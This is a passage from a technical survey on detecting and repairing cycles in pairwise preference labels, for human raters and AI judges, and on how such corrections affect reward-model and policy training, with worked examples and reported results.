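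Ishizaka and Siraj simulated matrices by drawing independent answers at random and adding random errors to the answers these implied. They chose the tolerance at which three quarters of the matrices had a consistency ratio below 0.1. This tolerance was 63.2 percent for three items, 59.3 percent for four and 57.3 percent for five, falling to 55.3 percent for nine. An expert who stays within the tolerance may therefore still fail Saaty's test at the end.

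The result of the percentage rule also depends on which item the program names first. With three items, a tolerance of 63.2 percent and an implied value of 3 for B over C, an answer of 7 passes because 3 is within the accepted range of 2.6 to 11.4. If the program asks for C over B instead, the same judgment is 1/7 and the implied value is 1/3. The answer now fails because 1/3 is outside the accepted range of 0.05 to 0.23. Measuring the disagreement as a ratio, as Koczkodaj's index does, avoids this.

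These tolerances can also let a cycle through. An answer of 2 would pass even if the implied value were as low as 0.74, which is below 1 and so reverses the preference. Ishizaka and Siraj therefore suggest a limit of 50 percent for answers of 2.

The program also checks all the other answers against the independent ones. If an independent answer is wrong, the program will flag correct answers that conflict with it. Ishizaka and Siraj acknowledge that the outcome may depend on which answers come first.

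### A live check on better-or-worse labels

Better-or-worse labels don't record the strength of a preference, so a developer can use only the direction of an implied answer, which makes the check simpler. Before the rater compares X with Y, the program looks for a chain of wins from one to the other. If a chain leads from X to Y and the rater picks Y, the new label completes a cycle. If there is no chain in either direction, neither answer can complete a cycle. The check needs no numerical threshold, and it finds cycles of any length even when some comparisons are missing.

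Checking labels as they are given requires one rater to compare several responses to the same prompt. If the labels came from different people, a rater alerted to a cycle would be asked to defend someone else's judgment. The check also requires comparisons that could complete a cycle. A program that saved time by filling in implied labels would skip the comparisons that could expose a mistake.

The last of three comparisons among A, B and C can complete a cycle only if the first two labels form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If A beats both B and C, the rater can choose either B or C without creating a cycle, so the last comparison doesn't test consistency.

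When the check finds a cycle, the latest label is a poor guess for the mistaken one. In the running example, suppose again that the true order is A, B, C, D and that C over A is the mistake. The order of the questions determines which label completes the cycle, and the table shows what happens if the rater then reverses that label.

| Last comparison | Rater's answer | Correct? | Order of A, B and C after reversing it |
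|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | C over A | no | A, B, C |
| A with B | A over B | yes | B, C, A |
| B with C | B over C | yes | C, A, B |

If the program asks the questions in random order, it raises the alarm after a correct answer two times out of three. A rater who changes that answer in response then has two wrong labels instead of one, and no cycle remains to reveal them.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, half of all circular triads have one wrong label and half have two. If the questions come in random order, the last label in a circular triad is therefore wrong exactly half the time. The other two labels are just as likely to be wrong, so an alarm is no reason to suspect the last one more.

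More comparisons can help locate the mistake. The typing error in the seven-item example also reversed the direction of the preference, so it would still complete a cycle if the labels recorded only wins and losses: item 4 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 5, and item 5 beats item 4. But only one of the three suspect triads would be circular, so the error could no longer be identified from the labels. If the expert answered the remaining five comparisons correctly, there would be three circular triads, and the wrong label would be the only one they all share.

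A developer therefore has to choose between asking the rater to recheck at once, while the rater remembers the responses, and waiting for evidence about which label is wrong. A developer who asks at once should have the program show all three comparisons again, not just the last, and preferably in a new order.

### Asking an AI judge again

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest AI counterpart to these methods, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which follows this approach and repeats every comparison. It compares criteria for judging responses, not the responses. One language model checks whether a response meets each criterion on a list, and the response's score is the weighted share it meets. A second model sets the weights by choosing which criterion in each pair matters more for the prompt.

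The second model sees each pair in both orders. A criterion wins if the model picks it both times; otherwise the pair counts as a tie. The method enters each win in a matrix as a fixed ratio α, calculates Saaty's consistency ratio, and accepts the matrix if the consistency ratio is no higher than a threshold τ. If it is higher, the model compares every pair again with all its earlier verdicts and reasons in the prompt. The new matrix replaces the old one only if its consistency ratio is lower. The model is told not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict, and that a request for review does not mean its first verdict was wrong.

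There is no single threshold; Yang and colleagues chose α and τ separately for each of six benchmarks and allowed one round of revision. Accuracy varied little across α values of 2 or more, and it generally improved as τ fell and more matrices were revised. If they tuned these settings on the same examples they tested on, the reported gains will be somewhat too high.

The method was also run without revision to isolate the effect of revision. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the response labeled as preferred in the benchmark.

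| Benchmark | Equal weights | Pairwise weights, no revision | Pairwise weights with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 75.2% | 76.2% |

Revision added 0.75 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points from pairwise weighting alone. It helped on five benchmarks and made no difference on JudgeBench.

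The comparison does not show that checking consistency caused the gain. Revision also gives the model a second look at every pair, with more information than it had the first time, and that alone could have produced the gain. The improvement at lower thresholds fits this explanation, because the extra revisions went to matrices that were already fairly consistent. A fairer test would have the model revise every matrix, then compare keeping the more consistent version with always keeping the revised one.

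The rule for accepting revisions also favours ties. Because every win gets the same ratio, even a ranking with no cycles counts as inconsistent, as Yang and colleagues recognise. If α is 3, such a ranking of three criteria has a consistency ratio of about 0.12. If the model changes its verdict on the lower two criteria to a tie, the ratio drops to zero, and the method accepts the change even if the original verdict was right. A developer adapting the method to response labels could avoid this by counting cycles and separately limiting new ties.

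Repeating every comparison takes many queries. Ten criteria need 90 for the first round and another 90 for the revision. A set of four responses would need only 12 per round, though each query would contain two full responses and could be much longer.

### How people respond to corrections

People may change an answer because a program flagged it, not because they think it was wrong. Ishizaka and Siraj warn that a person may revise a comparison "under the pressure of the software" and end up with a ranking they do not want. They are writing about programs that check a finished matrix, but people can feel the same pressure from a live alarm.

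Two papers have been cited as experimental evidence that people prefer the results of their uncorrected answers. The finding in *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares Llamas, 2009) is slightly weaker: removing intransitivities did not make the results represent the participants' preferences better. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* (Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues) describes the experiment, in which eighteen students compared cars, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies, and most of the students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. *A note on consistency improvements of AHP paired comparison data* (Gaul and Gastes, 2012) offers an explanation of why consistency adjustments are "not necessarily helpful" for finding acceptable weights.

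The students in Linares Llamas's experiment did not make the corrections themselves, so the result is stronger evidence against automatic repair than against asking the rater. Linares Llamas suggested repeating the experiment with interactive corrections. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014) did so with 31 people in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*. *Are inconsistent decision better?*, by Ishizaka and Antoniades, reports a later extension to 62 people.

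The participants compared five ways of travelling to an airport, which is a matter of taste, and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, which have correct answers. If the consistency ratio was 10 percent or more, the program showed the most inconsistent comparison and invited the participant to change it. Anyone who declined saw the next most inconsistent one. Participants then chose between the rankings from their original answers, their own revisions and an automatic correction, without knowing which was which.

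Consistency improved in all 73 cases where the program applied the interactive method. For travel, 12 people preferred the original ranking, 13 their revised one and 14 the automatic one, so there was no clear preference. For distances, 12 preferred the original ranking, 18 their revised one and 4 the automatic one. People clearly liked the automatic ranking least here, but the difference between the original and revised rankings could easily be due to chance.

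Revising their answers made people more consistent but not noticeably more accurate. The original answers were closest to the truth for 18 people, the automatic correction for 7 and the revised answers for 6. The average error in the weights was 0.047 for the original answers, 0.045 for the revised answers and 0.070 for the automatic correction.

General advice to be consistent may not reduce inconsistency. In *The effect of trial repetition and problem size on the consistency* (Bureš, Ponce and colleagues, 2019), 107 students compared between three and ten criteria for choosing a car, and did the whole task three times. Before the second round, the researchers explained inconsistency and asked the students to minimise it. With three criteria, inconsistency fell on three of the four measures between the first and second rounds, but with ten criteria it rose on all four between the first and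 third. These changes were statistically significant.

Tiredness may explain much of the increase, since each student made 492 comparisons in total and no group repeated the task without the explanation. The program also did not point out specific contradictions. The results still favour checking small sets, such as three or four responses to a prompt.

None of these experiments tested an alarm for cycles in better-or-worse labels. Their participants adjusted how strongly they preferred one option, perhaps often when they had already chosen the right one. A cycle is a more serious contradiction than a misjudged strength. A live check may also catch slips, such as clicking the wrong button, which a rater can correct without changing their mind. To find out whether the corrections help, a developer should keep both the original and the revised labels and compare each set with fresh judgments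 of the same responses.

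## Correcting a finished dataset before training

A developer who finds a cycle in a finished dataset can delete a label, reverse it, mark the pair as a tie, give the label less weight in training, or have someone compare the responses again. Most of these options involve guessing which label is wrong, and that guess is often incorrect when there are only a few responses per prompt. In the training experiments so far, consistency has improved much more than quality.

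### What each choice does to the scores

Suppose a rater ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, and the last label is a mistake. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels alone gives all three responses equal scores. The table shows the best fit when the developer changes only how the C over A label counts.

| Treatment of C over A | Lead of A over B, and of B over C | Chance that A beats C |
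|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0 | 50% |
| Halve its weight | 0.53 | 74% |
| Mark it as a tie | 0.76 | 82% |
| Delete it | grows without limit | approaches 100% |
| Reverse it | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

Halving a label's weight means multiplying its loss by one half. A tie counts as half a win for each response. After a deletion or reversal, the labels form a ranking, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until a prior stops it or training ends.

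Deleting one label from a three-label cycle picks a ranking. If the labels are A over B, B over C, and C over A, deleting A over B leaves B ranked first and A last. Reversing that label gives the same ranking, but with three labels supporting it instead of two. A developer who doesn't want to pick a ranking has to delete all three.

Marking all three labels as ties changes nothing, because three ties produce the same total loss as the cycle, whatever scores the model gives.

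Reversing a suspect label is the riskiest correction. If the label was right, deleting it loses some information, but reversing it adds a false label. Reversal reduces the number of false labels only if more than half of the suspect labels are wrong.

### Choosing the label to change

Mikhailov and Siraj look for the reversal that removes the most circular triads. For each label, their method takes the loser's total number of wins and subtracts the winner's. It reverses the label with the largest difference, recounts the wins, and repeats until no cycle remains. By the win-count formula, a reversal removes

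loser's wins − winner's wins + 1

circular triads. This is the number of circular triads that contain the label, minus the number that its reversal would create.

In the example of five responses whose true order is A, B, C, D, E, one label wrongly prefers E to A. The loser of that comparison, A, has three wins and the winner, E, has one, so the difference is 2. No other label has a difference above zero, so the method reverses this one, which corrects the mistake and removes all three circular triads in one step.

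The method can also face an arbitrary choice. In Mikhailov and Siraj's example, the five-item matrix that passes Saaty's test despite four circular triads, the labels preferring item 3 over item 1 and item 4 over item 3 tie at the first step. The method uses the preference strengths to break the tie. It reverses item 4 over item 3, which disagrees slightly more with the other comparisons, and then item 5 over item 3, so item 3 finishes first. If the tie had gone the other way, the method would have reversed item 3's wins over items 1 and 2, and item 3 would have finished last. Both repairs change two labels, the fewest possible. The method chose between them on a small difference in measured disagreement, 1.12 against 1.06, and even that difference couldn't be calculated from better-or-worse labels.

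Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, list all the smallest repairs instead of settling on one. They ask how few entries of a matrix an expert would have to change to bring an inconsistency index within its limit. Write a_ij for the logarithm of a stated ratio, x_ij for the logarithm of its corrected value, and s_ij for a switch that is either 0 or 1. The program then looks for values that

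minimise Σ s_ij, subject to index ≤ limit and |x_ij − a_ij| ≤ 2M × s_ij for every pair,

where M is the logarithm of the largest ratio allowed. With its switch at 0, an entry has to keep its stated value. With its switch at 1, it can take any allowed value. Once the program has found a solution, it rules that one out and searches again, until it has found every equally small set of changes.

They test this on a matrix from Saaty's book, in which someone compared how far six cities are from Philadelphia. They introduce one error at a time. The last column of the table gives the number of circular triads that would remain if the matrix recorded only which city is farther.

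| Error | Consistency ratio | Single entries that would repair it | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | none needed | 0 |
| Cairo against Tokyo, 3 for 1/3 | 0.081 | none, because the matrix still passes | 0 |
| Cairo against Chicago, 1/8 for 8 | 0.580 | 1, the correct one | 2 |
| Cairo against Chicago, 2 for 8 | 0.108 | 6 of 15 | 0 |

Like a count of cycles, the program finds the gross error but misses the swap of two neighbours in the ranking. For the mild error, it leaves six suspect entries. Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz recommend asking the expert to reconsider these, which is less work than repeating all 15 comparisons.

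For better-or-worse labels, the smallest repair is to delete the minimum feedback arc set, which is the smallest set of labels whose removal leaves no cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a greedy method that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. The method builds a ranking from both ends. It puts any response with no losses in the next open place from the front, and any response with no wins in the next open place from the back. If there is neither, it puts the response with the most wins minus losses in the next open place from the front. It then ignores the responses it has placed and repeats these steps with the rest. Finally, it deletes every label that contradicts the ranking.

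In the five-response example, the result depends on how the method breaks ties. Every response has at least one win and one loss, and A and B each have three wins and one loss. The table shows every possible outcome.

| Picked first | Final ranking | Labels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D, E | E over A |
| B, then A | B, A, C, D, E | E over A, A over B |
| B, C, then A | B, C, A, D, E | E over A, A over B, A over C |
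| B, C, then D | B, C, D, E, A | A over B, A over C, A over D |
| B, C, then E | B, C, E, A, D | A over B, A over C, D over E |

If the method breaks ties at random, it deletes the false label and no others half of the time. In one case out of six, it deletes three correct labels and keeps the false one. A program that tries all 120 possible rankings finds that E over A is the only label whose deletion alone removes every cycle.

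### How often the suspect label is wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that false labels lie in more cycles than true ones. They assume that the responses have a true order and that each label is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. A false label between two responses forms a circular triad with any response ranked between them if the other two labels are right, which happens with probability p². A true label can belong to a circular triad only if at least one of the other two labels is wrong.

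Counting every possible third response among n gives the expected number of circular triads for each kind of label:

- false label: (d − 1)p² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)
- true label: (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)

On average, a false label lies in (d − 1)(2p − 1) more circular triads than a true one, where d is the distance between the two responses in the true ranking and p is the probability that a label is right. With eight responses, p = 0.8 and d = 5, a false label lies in 2.9 circular triads on average and a true one in 0.5. The averages are equal for neighbouring responses, where d = 1, although the paper says that false labels lie in more circular triads at any distance. The argument therefore doesn't help with neighbouring pairs, which raters most often get wrong.

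The paper tests the idea in a simulation with 8 to 12 responses and labels that are right 70 to 90 percent of the time. The greedy method deletes a false label 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent when labels are picked at random. Its rate rises from 76.3 percent with 8 responses to 91.6 percent with 12.

Datasets with several responses per prompt often have only four, and with four, the share of deleted labels that are actually wrong is much lower. This share can be calculated exactly because the six pairwise labels have only 64 possible patterns. Suppose each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and for every prompt with a cycle, the developer deletes one label whose removal breaks all the cycles, choosing at random if several would. Only 54 percent of the deleted labels would then be wrong.

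That average combines two cases. If the prompt has two circular triads, they share one label, and that label is false 78 percent of the time. If it has one circular triad, as in the running example, changing any of its three labels is an equally small repair, and a label chosen at random from the three is false only 37 percent of the time. A sensible rule would be to delete the label when there is a single smallest repair and otherwise ask again about all three pairs. This is usually affordable with an AI judge, since only about 15 percent of prompts would have exactly one circular triad.

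Deleting one label per cyclic prompt would leave most errors in place, even if each deletion were likely to remove a false label. In this calculation, it removes 23 percent of the false labels and lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 8.1 percent. The calculation assumes independent errors, so it does not account for consistent biases.

### Training a judge on filtered labels

Yu and colleagues tested whether their filtering method, ELSPR, improves a model trained to judge answers. They took answers from 14 language models to each question in AlpacaEval, had Qwen2.5-Max compare every pair in both orders, and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the verdicts. They tested on answers from seven other models.

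The filter works on whole groups of responses connected by cycles. Within each group, it replaces the original arrows with a ranking by number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties. It then keeps only the judge's verdicts that agree with the new graph, which is about 80 percent of them.

This filter affects more labels than the smallest repair. In the five-response example, every response is in at least one cycle. A and B tie on three wins, and D and E tie on one, so the filter drops the correct labels A over B and D over E along with the false label E over A. In the running example, A, B and C tie on two wins each, so the filter drops all three labels in the cycle and keeps D's three losses.

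Yu and colleagues trained a separate judge on each of AlpacaEval's five question sets, with and without the filter, and tested every judge on all five sets. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | All verdicts | Filtered verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in cyclic groups | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Agreement with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Rank correlation with human rankings of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

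The gain in agreement ranged from 0 to 1.2 points. The human labels cover about 650 questions, so the average gain of 0.6 points is about four questions. Qwen2.5-Max, the judge that supplied the verdicts, has 68 percent of its responses in cyclic groups, more than the filtered models, yet it agrees with people more often than they do, 68.9 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues also deleted 20 percent of the verdicts at random, to check that the filter does more than shrink the dataset. When they tested each judge on the kind of question it had trained on, the share of responses in cyclic groups averaged about 60 percent with random deletion, 60 percent with all the verdicts and 47 percent with the filter, so the choice of which verdicts to delete mattered for consistency. When they measured agreement with people, they compared the filter only with the full data, so their results don't show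 whether that choice also mattered for accuracy.

The control also doesn't show whether removing cycles caused the effect. The judge had to name a winner each time, so if its verdict changed when the two responses swapped places, at most one of the two verdicts can agree with the rebuilt graph, and the filter removes at least one of them. Training on the remaining verdicts could make a model less sensitive to order, which would by itself lower a measure that counts order-dependent verdicts as ties. A better control would delete order-dependent verdicts without looking at cycles.

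Liu, Guo and colleagues found the same split between consistency and accuracy with human labels. Their method, REPAIR, replaces the whole set of labels instead of only deleting suspect ones. It calculates a win-loss rate for each response (wins minus losses, divided by number of comparisons), ranks the responses by that rate, and writes a new label for every pair whose responses differ in rank.

Llama 3 8B was trained either on the Summarize from Feedback labels with 10 percent reversed or on a repaired version of them. Training on the repaired labels raised the share of five-item groups without a cycle from 91.9 to 95.4 percent, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two summaries swapped places from 88.4 to 91.2 percent. Agreement with people barely changed, going from 70.3 to 70.1 percent. The repair also more than doubled the number of labels, from 14,800 to 30,900, so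 the gain in consistency may be partly due to the extra data.

Sparse comparisons may explain why accuracy didn't improve. A summary that won its only comparison, perhaps against the worst summary in the set, has a win-loss rate of 1. A summary that won three out of four comparisons has a rate of 0.5. The first summary therefore ranks above the second and is labeled as preferred, though nobody compared the two.

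### Training a policy on corrected comparisons

Liu, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to training a policy, the language model that writes the responses. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, corrects labels during training instead of in a finished dataset. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the judge Qwen3-32B compares every pair. The greedy method deletes the labels that contradict its ranking, and each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The training algorithm rescales the rewards among the responses to each prompt and reinforces those that did better than average.

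They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts and evaluated it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Treatment of the comparisons | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, reward is the win rate | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Delete a random label from each cycle | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Reverse a random label in each cycle | 51.0 | 1.0 |
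| HodgeRank scores | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 | 1.1 |

The model scored 49.1 before this training, so most of the improvement came from training on comparisons, whether or not they were corrected. Correction added 1.3 points, but that difference could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.7, given five runs per method and standard deviations near 1.

The HodgeRank result also gives an idea of the noise. If no pair ties, HodgeRank's score for a response is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. Rescaling these scores within the group gives the same reward as the uncorrected win rate. The 0.9-point gap between the two methods must therefore come from their handling of ties or from chance, and it is more than twice the gap between HodgeRank and Topological Consensus Rewards.

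Repeating the experiment with four different sets of instructions for the judge gave stronger evidence. Topological Consensus Rewards beat the uncorrected win rate each time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. It also beat it with a smaller policy, Qwen3-8B, by 52.5 to 51.9. A small real benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain because one of the four repeats used the same stated setup as the main experiment and scored 51.8 instead of 52.9.

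The paper takes the poor result for reversal as a sign that reversing a "high-conflict" label does harm. But it tested reversing a random label in each cycle, and in the calculation for four responses most labels in a cycle were correct, so random reversal should do harm. The experiment doesn't test Mikhailov and Siraj's approach of reversing the label whose reversal removes the most circular triads.

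### Finding bad labels without cycles

Most preference datasets have no cycles to correct, but a developer can still compare each label with the prediction of a reward model trained on other labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 million public preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, keeping 26 million of them.

They began with a small set of pairs that people had checked carefully, using search engines and other tools. They trained a reward model on AI-labelled data and compared its preferences with the human labels. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. For each pair that it got right with probability p, they retrieved up to 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is one pair at 90 percent confidence and four at 60 percent. A group of language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs,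 with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the relabelling was concentrated on the kinds of prompt where the reward model was weakest.

For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, they relied on agreement between models. They kept a pair if its label matched the prediction of a reward model trained only on human-checked labels, and also matched that of either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. They then tried reversing the labels of the pairs that failed this test instead of discarding them.

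People who checked a sample agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the reversed ones. When two older reward models filtered the data, those figures were 71 and 60 percent. Reversing a label is worthwhile when the evidence against it is as strong as in the first case, but a single circular triad is much weaker evidence.

The human labels accounted for most of the difference in benchmark scores. The table shows the average scores after eight rounds for reward models trained on different versions of the data.

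| Data | With human-checked labels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered, with discarded labels reversed | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The unfiltered data gave a score of 72.2. Without human guidance, filtering by models added 2 points, and reversing the discarded labels added almost nothing. Models can agree and all make the same mistake, just as a single judge can be consistent but wrong. The human-checked labels provide outside evidence, which consistency indices lack.

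Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss to allow for wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, work with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the chosen response is really better with probability p, and the label has a probability ε of having been flipped, the chance of seeing the label is

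(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Training then maximises this probability instead of p. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards a label with a strength of 1 − p, so the labels that the model finds least plausible pull hardest. The new loss multiplies that strength by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

If the model gives a label only a 5 percent chance of being right, ordinary DPO updates toward that label with a strength of 0.95. Setting ε to 0.2 reduces the strength to 0.12. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 the update changes direction, as if the label were reversed. The same formula can therefore reduce a label's weight, ignore the label or reverse it.

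Earlier methods of this kind use the same ε for every label. Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate it for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is to the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. They tested this by reversing labels in UltraFeedback and training Pythia-1B, a small language model. The table shows how often the trained models preferred the better response.

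| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Best of four other methods | Separate ε for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The test favours the method, because the formula that chose which labels to reverse used the same kinds of features as the method. The first row is better evidence about real data, since the researchers reversed no labels there. Accuracy was still nearly 5 points higher than with ordinary DPO. The model's own answers did not improve. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, their win rate was 66.9 percent, against 67.0 percent for ordinary DPO.

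Because ε can depend on length, this approach can in principle reduce the effect of length-related errors, which cycles can't reveal. But it needs another signal to distinguish those errors from a real preference for longer answers, and without human-checked labels, that signal comes mainly from the model itself.

### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compares the accuracy of the same reward model trained with and without cyclic labels. Yu and colleagues train a judge model that picks the better of two responses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues train a policy. Liu, Zeng and colleagues do train reward models on filtered data, but their filter doesn't use cycles.

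A direct test would need a dataset with at least four responses per prompt and a separate label for every pair. The developer would train four reward models: one on all the labels, one after deleting the smallest set of labels whose removal breaks every cycle, one after deleting the same number at random, and one after deleting the same number to which another reward model assigns the lowest probability. The developer would then test all four on the same human-checked pairs. The test would have to be large, because if deletion lowers the share of false labels only from 10 to 8.1 percent, as the calculation for four responses suggests, the effect on accuracy could easily be smaller than the variation between training runs.

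## Cycles produced by pooling raters who disagree

Deleting or reversing a label to break a cycle assumes that at least one label in the cycle is wrong. If the labels come from several people, each label may correctly record what its rater preferred. In that case, the cycle comes from pooling the labels, and breaking it means deleting or reversing a correct record of someone's preference.

### Three consistent raters and a cyclic majority

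The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in eighteenth-century France. Three raters rank the same three responses.

| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Suppose one rater ranks three responses A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle in the majority's preferences is called a Condorcet cycle.

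Reversing any one of the three majority preferences removes the cycle but favors one rater. The result is exactly that rater's ranking, which agrees with each of the other two raters on only one of the three pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all nine labels gives the responses equal scores, because each wins three of its six comparisons.

Even when the raters' opinions stay the same, the number of cycles a developer sees depends on who labels which pair. If one rater labels all three pairs, there is never a cycle. If the developer picks a rater at random, independently for each pair, a cycle appears a third of the time, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. If each rater labels one pair, with the pairs assigned at random, a cycle appears half the time.

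### Two camps that look like guesswork

Pooled labels can form cycles even when the majority's preferences don't. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, perhaps because one group likes short answers and the other likes long ones. If the developer picks a rater at random for each pair, each label is equally likely to go either way, and on average a quarter of the triads are cyclic, the same share as if everyone had guessed. No rater has made an error, and there is no Condorcet cycle because the two groups tie on every pair.

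If the camps are unequal, with a share q of the raters in one and the rest in the other, the chance of a cycle is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

This is 21 percent for a 70–30 split and 9 percent for a 90–10 split.

The cycle rate would also be 9 percent if all the raters agreed on the order but got each label wrong 10 percent of the time. If each label comes from a new, randomly chosen rater, any given pattern of labels is equally likely in both situations, so no index calculated from the pooled labels can distinguish a 10 percent minority from a 10 percent error rate.

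### Consistency within raters, agreement between them

In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith used two coefficients to deal with cycles produced by pooling raters who disagree. The coefficient of consistence measures how consistent one rater's labels are, and the coefficient of agreement, u, measures how much the raters agree with one another.

To calculate u, a developer first counts how many raters chose each response in each pair. Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* sets these counts out in a table with a row and a column for each item. If k of m raters prefer A to B, the number of pairs of raters who agree about A and B is

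k(k − 1)/2 + (m − k)(m − k − 1)/2.

The developer adds this up over all pairs of responses and divides by the largest possible total, which gives the share of agreements, s. The coefficient is then u = 2s − 1.

Kendall's coefficient of agreement is 1 when all raters agree completely. Its minimum is −1 only for two raters, because when three or more people choose between two options, at least two must agree. R Documentation's *Kendall's Coefficient of Agreement*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the minimum as −1/(m − 1) when the number of raters, m, is even and −1/m when it is odd.

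Condorcet's three raters split two to one on every pair of responses, so only one of the three pairs of raters agrees on each comparison. This gives s = 1/3 and u = −1/3, the lowest possible u for three raters, although each rater has a coefficient of consistence of 1.

The table compares several groups of raters, all judging three responses.

| Raters | Consistence of each rater | Agreement | Cyclic triads with a random rater for each pair |
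|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with the same ranking | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Condorcet's three | 1 | −0.33 | 33% |
| Two opposite camps of five | 1 | −0.11 | 25% |
| Ten who guess | 0.75 on average | 0 on average | 25% |
| Ten with the same cyclic preference | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Agreement barely distinguishes the two camps from the guessers, and with camps of 50 it would be −0.01, even closer to zero. Consistence does distinguish them, but only over many prompts, because guessers often avoid a cycle by chance. Low agreement on a single prompt also means little in a small group, because three raters who guess will reach the minimum of −1/3 on 42 percent of prompts.

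### Testing each rater first

A pooled cycle can arise because individual raters contradict themselves, raters disagree with one another, or both. A developer should therefore test each rater's labels separately before testing the pool. Suppose the raters belong to two equal camps and each gets 5 percent of labels wrong by their own standards. About 4.75 percent of triads labelled by one rater will be cyclic, compared with 25 percent in the pool. Only the single-rater figure reflects how careful the raters are.

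For this test, every label needs a rater identifier, and some raters must have judged all three pairs in a triad. A developer can arrange this without paying for more labels by sending all the comparisons for a prompt to one rater. Measuring agreement costs more because several raters have to judge the same pairs. According to R Documentation, the standard formula for u requires each rater to judge every pair exactly once. With four responses and three raters, that takes 18 labels per prompt instead of six, so a developer may want to measure agreement only on a sample.

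Having the same rater judge the same pair twice also helps, since a real preference should recur and a slip is unlikely to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label, and repeating 5 percent of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The raters in that example share no items, so the repeats would measure how stable each rater's labels are but not how much the raters agree.

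Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For a rater who gives the same answer again 90 percent of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to catch someone who is guessing, but not to rank careful raters against one another.

A panel of AI judges needs the same test. The developer already knows which model gave each label, and can ask it again cheaply.

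### Pooling graded comparisons

Siraj and colleagues found that combining the judgments of a group reduces cardinal inconsistency but not necessarily ordinal inconsistency, so adding raters may not remove cycles.

Analysts often combine raters' ratios by taking their geometric mean, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. The contradiction in a triad is a sum of logarithms, so the group's contradiction is the average of the raters' contradictions. Contradictions in opposite directions cancel, and the average can't exceed the largest individual contradiction in size.

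Suppose each of the three raters judges the preferred response in every pair to be 2 times as good as the other. Two raters then put A at 2 times B and one puts it at half of B, so the geometric mean is (2 × 2 × 1/2)^(1/3) = 1.26. The same calculation gives 1.26 for B over C and for C over A. The discrepancy T is 2 for each rater and for the group, so pooling changes neither Saaty's index nor Koczkodaj's. But pooling creates a cycle that none of the raters had, and the group's consistency ratio of about 0.05 passes Saaty's test.

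The cycle disappears if each rater's preference strengths are consistent. If each rater rates their top response 2 times as high as the middle one and 4 times as high as the last, the geometric mean of the raters' ratios is 1 for all three pairs, and the group is indifferent. Better-or-worse labels leave out these strengths, so pooling the labels can produce a cycle where there should be a tie.

### When majority cycles become almost certain

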